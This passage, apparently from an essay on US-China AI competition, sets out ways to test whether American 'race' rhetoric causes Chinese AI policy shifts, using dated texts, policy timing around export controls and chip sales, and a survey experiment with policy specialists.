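A proper test of whether the frame helps to cause a race would start with dated texts from both countries in their original languages, classified by frame and stance. A researcher would match them to dated policy decisions, such as export controls, budgets and safety rules, and to events that changed what people knew about AI, such as the release of R1 or Kimi K3. If race talk has an effect of its own, American race talk should help to predict Chinese decisions even after the researcher accounts for American policies and new models, whereas it should not if capabilities drive everything.

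*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* dated the American turn to hostile language to March 2018 and the Chinese turn to May 2019. It shows that such a collection is feasible but easy to misread. The American turn came first, as the causal claim predicts. But the United States also put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, which could explain the change in Chinese language even if American speeches had no effect.

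Speeches can also precede policies without causing them. Three weeks before the export controls of October 2022, Jake Sullivan said America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", but his colleagues must already have been drafting the controls by then. Testing whether a speech influenced a decision therefore requires knowing when officials began working on it, and governments seldom publish that date.

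Periods when American words and actions conflicted are the most informative. If China responds mainly to words, its policies should have hardened after July 2025, and if it responds mainly to actions, they should have softened. Neither prediction fully matches what happened. AI Plus did not mention a rival, but China's drive to make its own chips continued after H20 sales resumed, and in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the more powerful H200. Permission to buy some chips may not have outweighed years of restrictions, or China may have wanted its own chips whatever Washington did, as its 2014 goal suggests.

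Researchers could test the effect of the wording by showing some Chinese policy specialists the first sentence of the Action Plan and others a version that does not mention a race, then asking both groups how strictly China should regulate its most powerful models. If those who read the original wanted weaker rules, that would support what the participant in Shanghai said. Historians would need decision-makers' drafts, minutes and memoirs to find out whether the wording ever influenced them in the same way.
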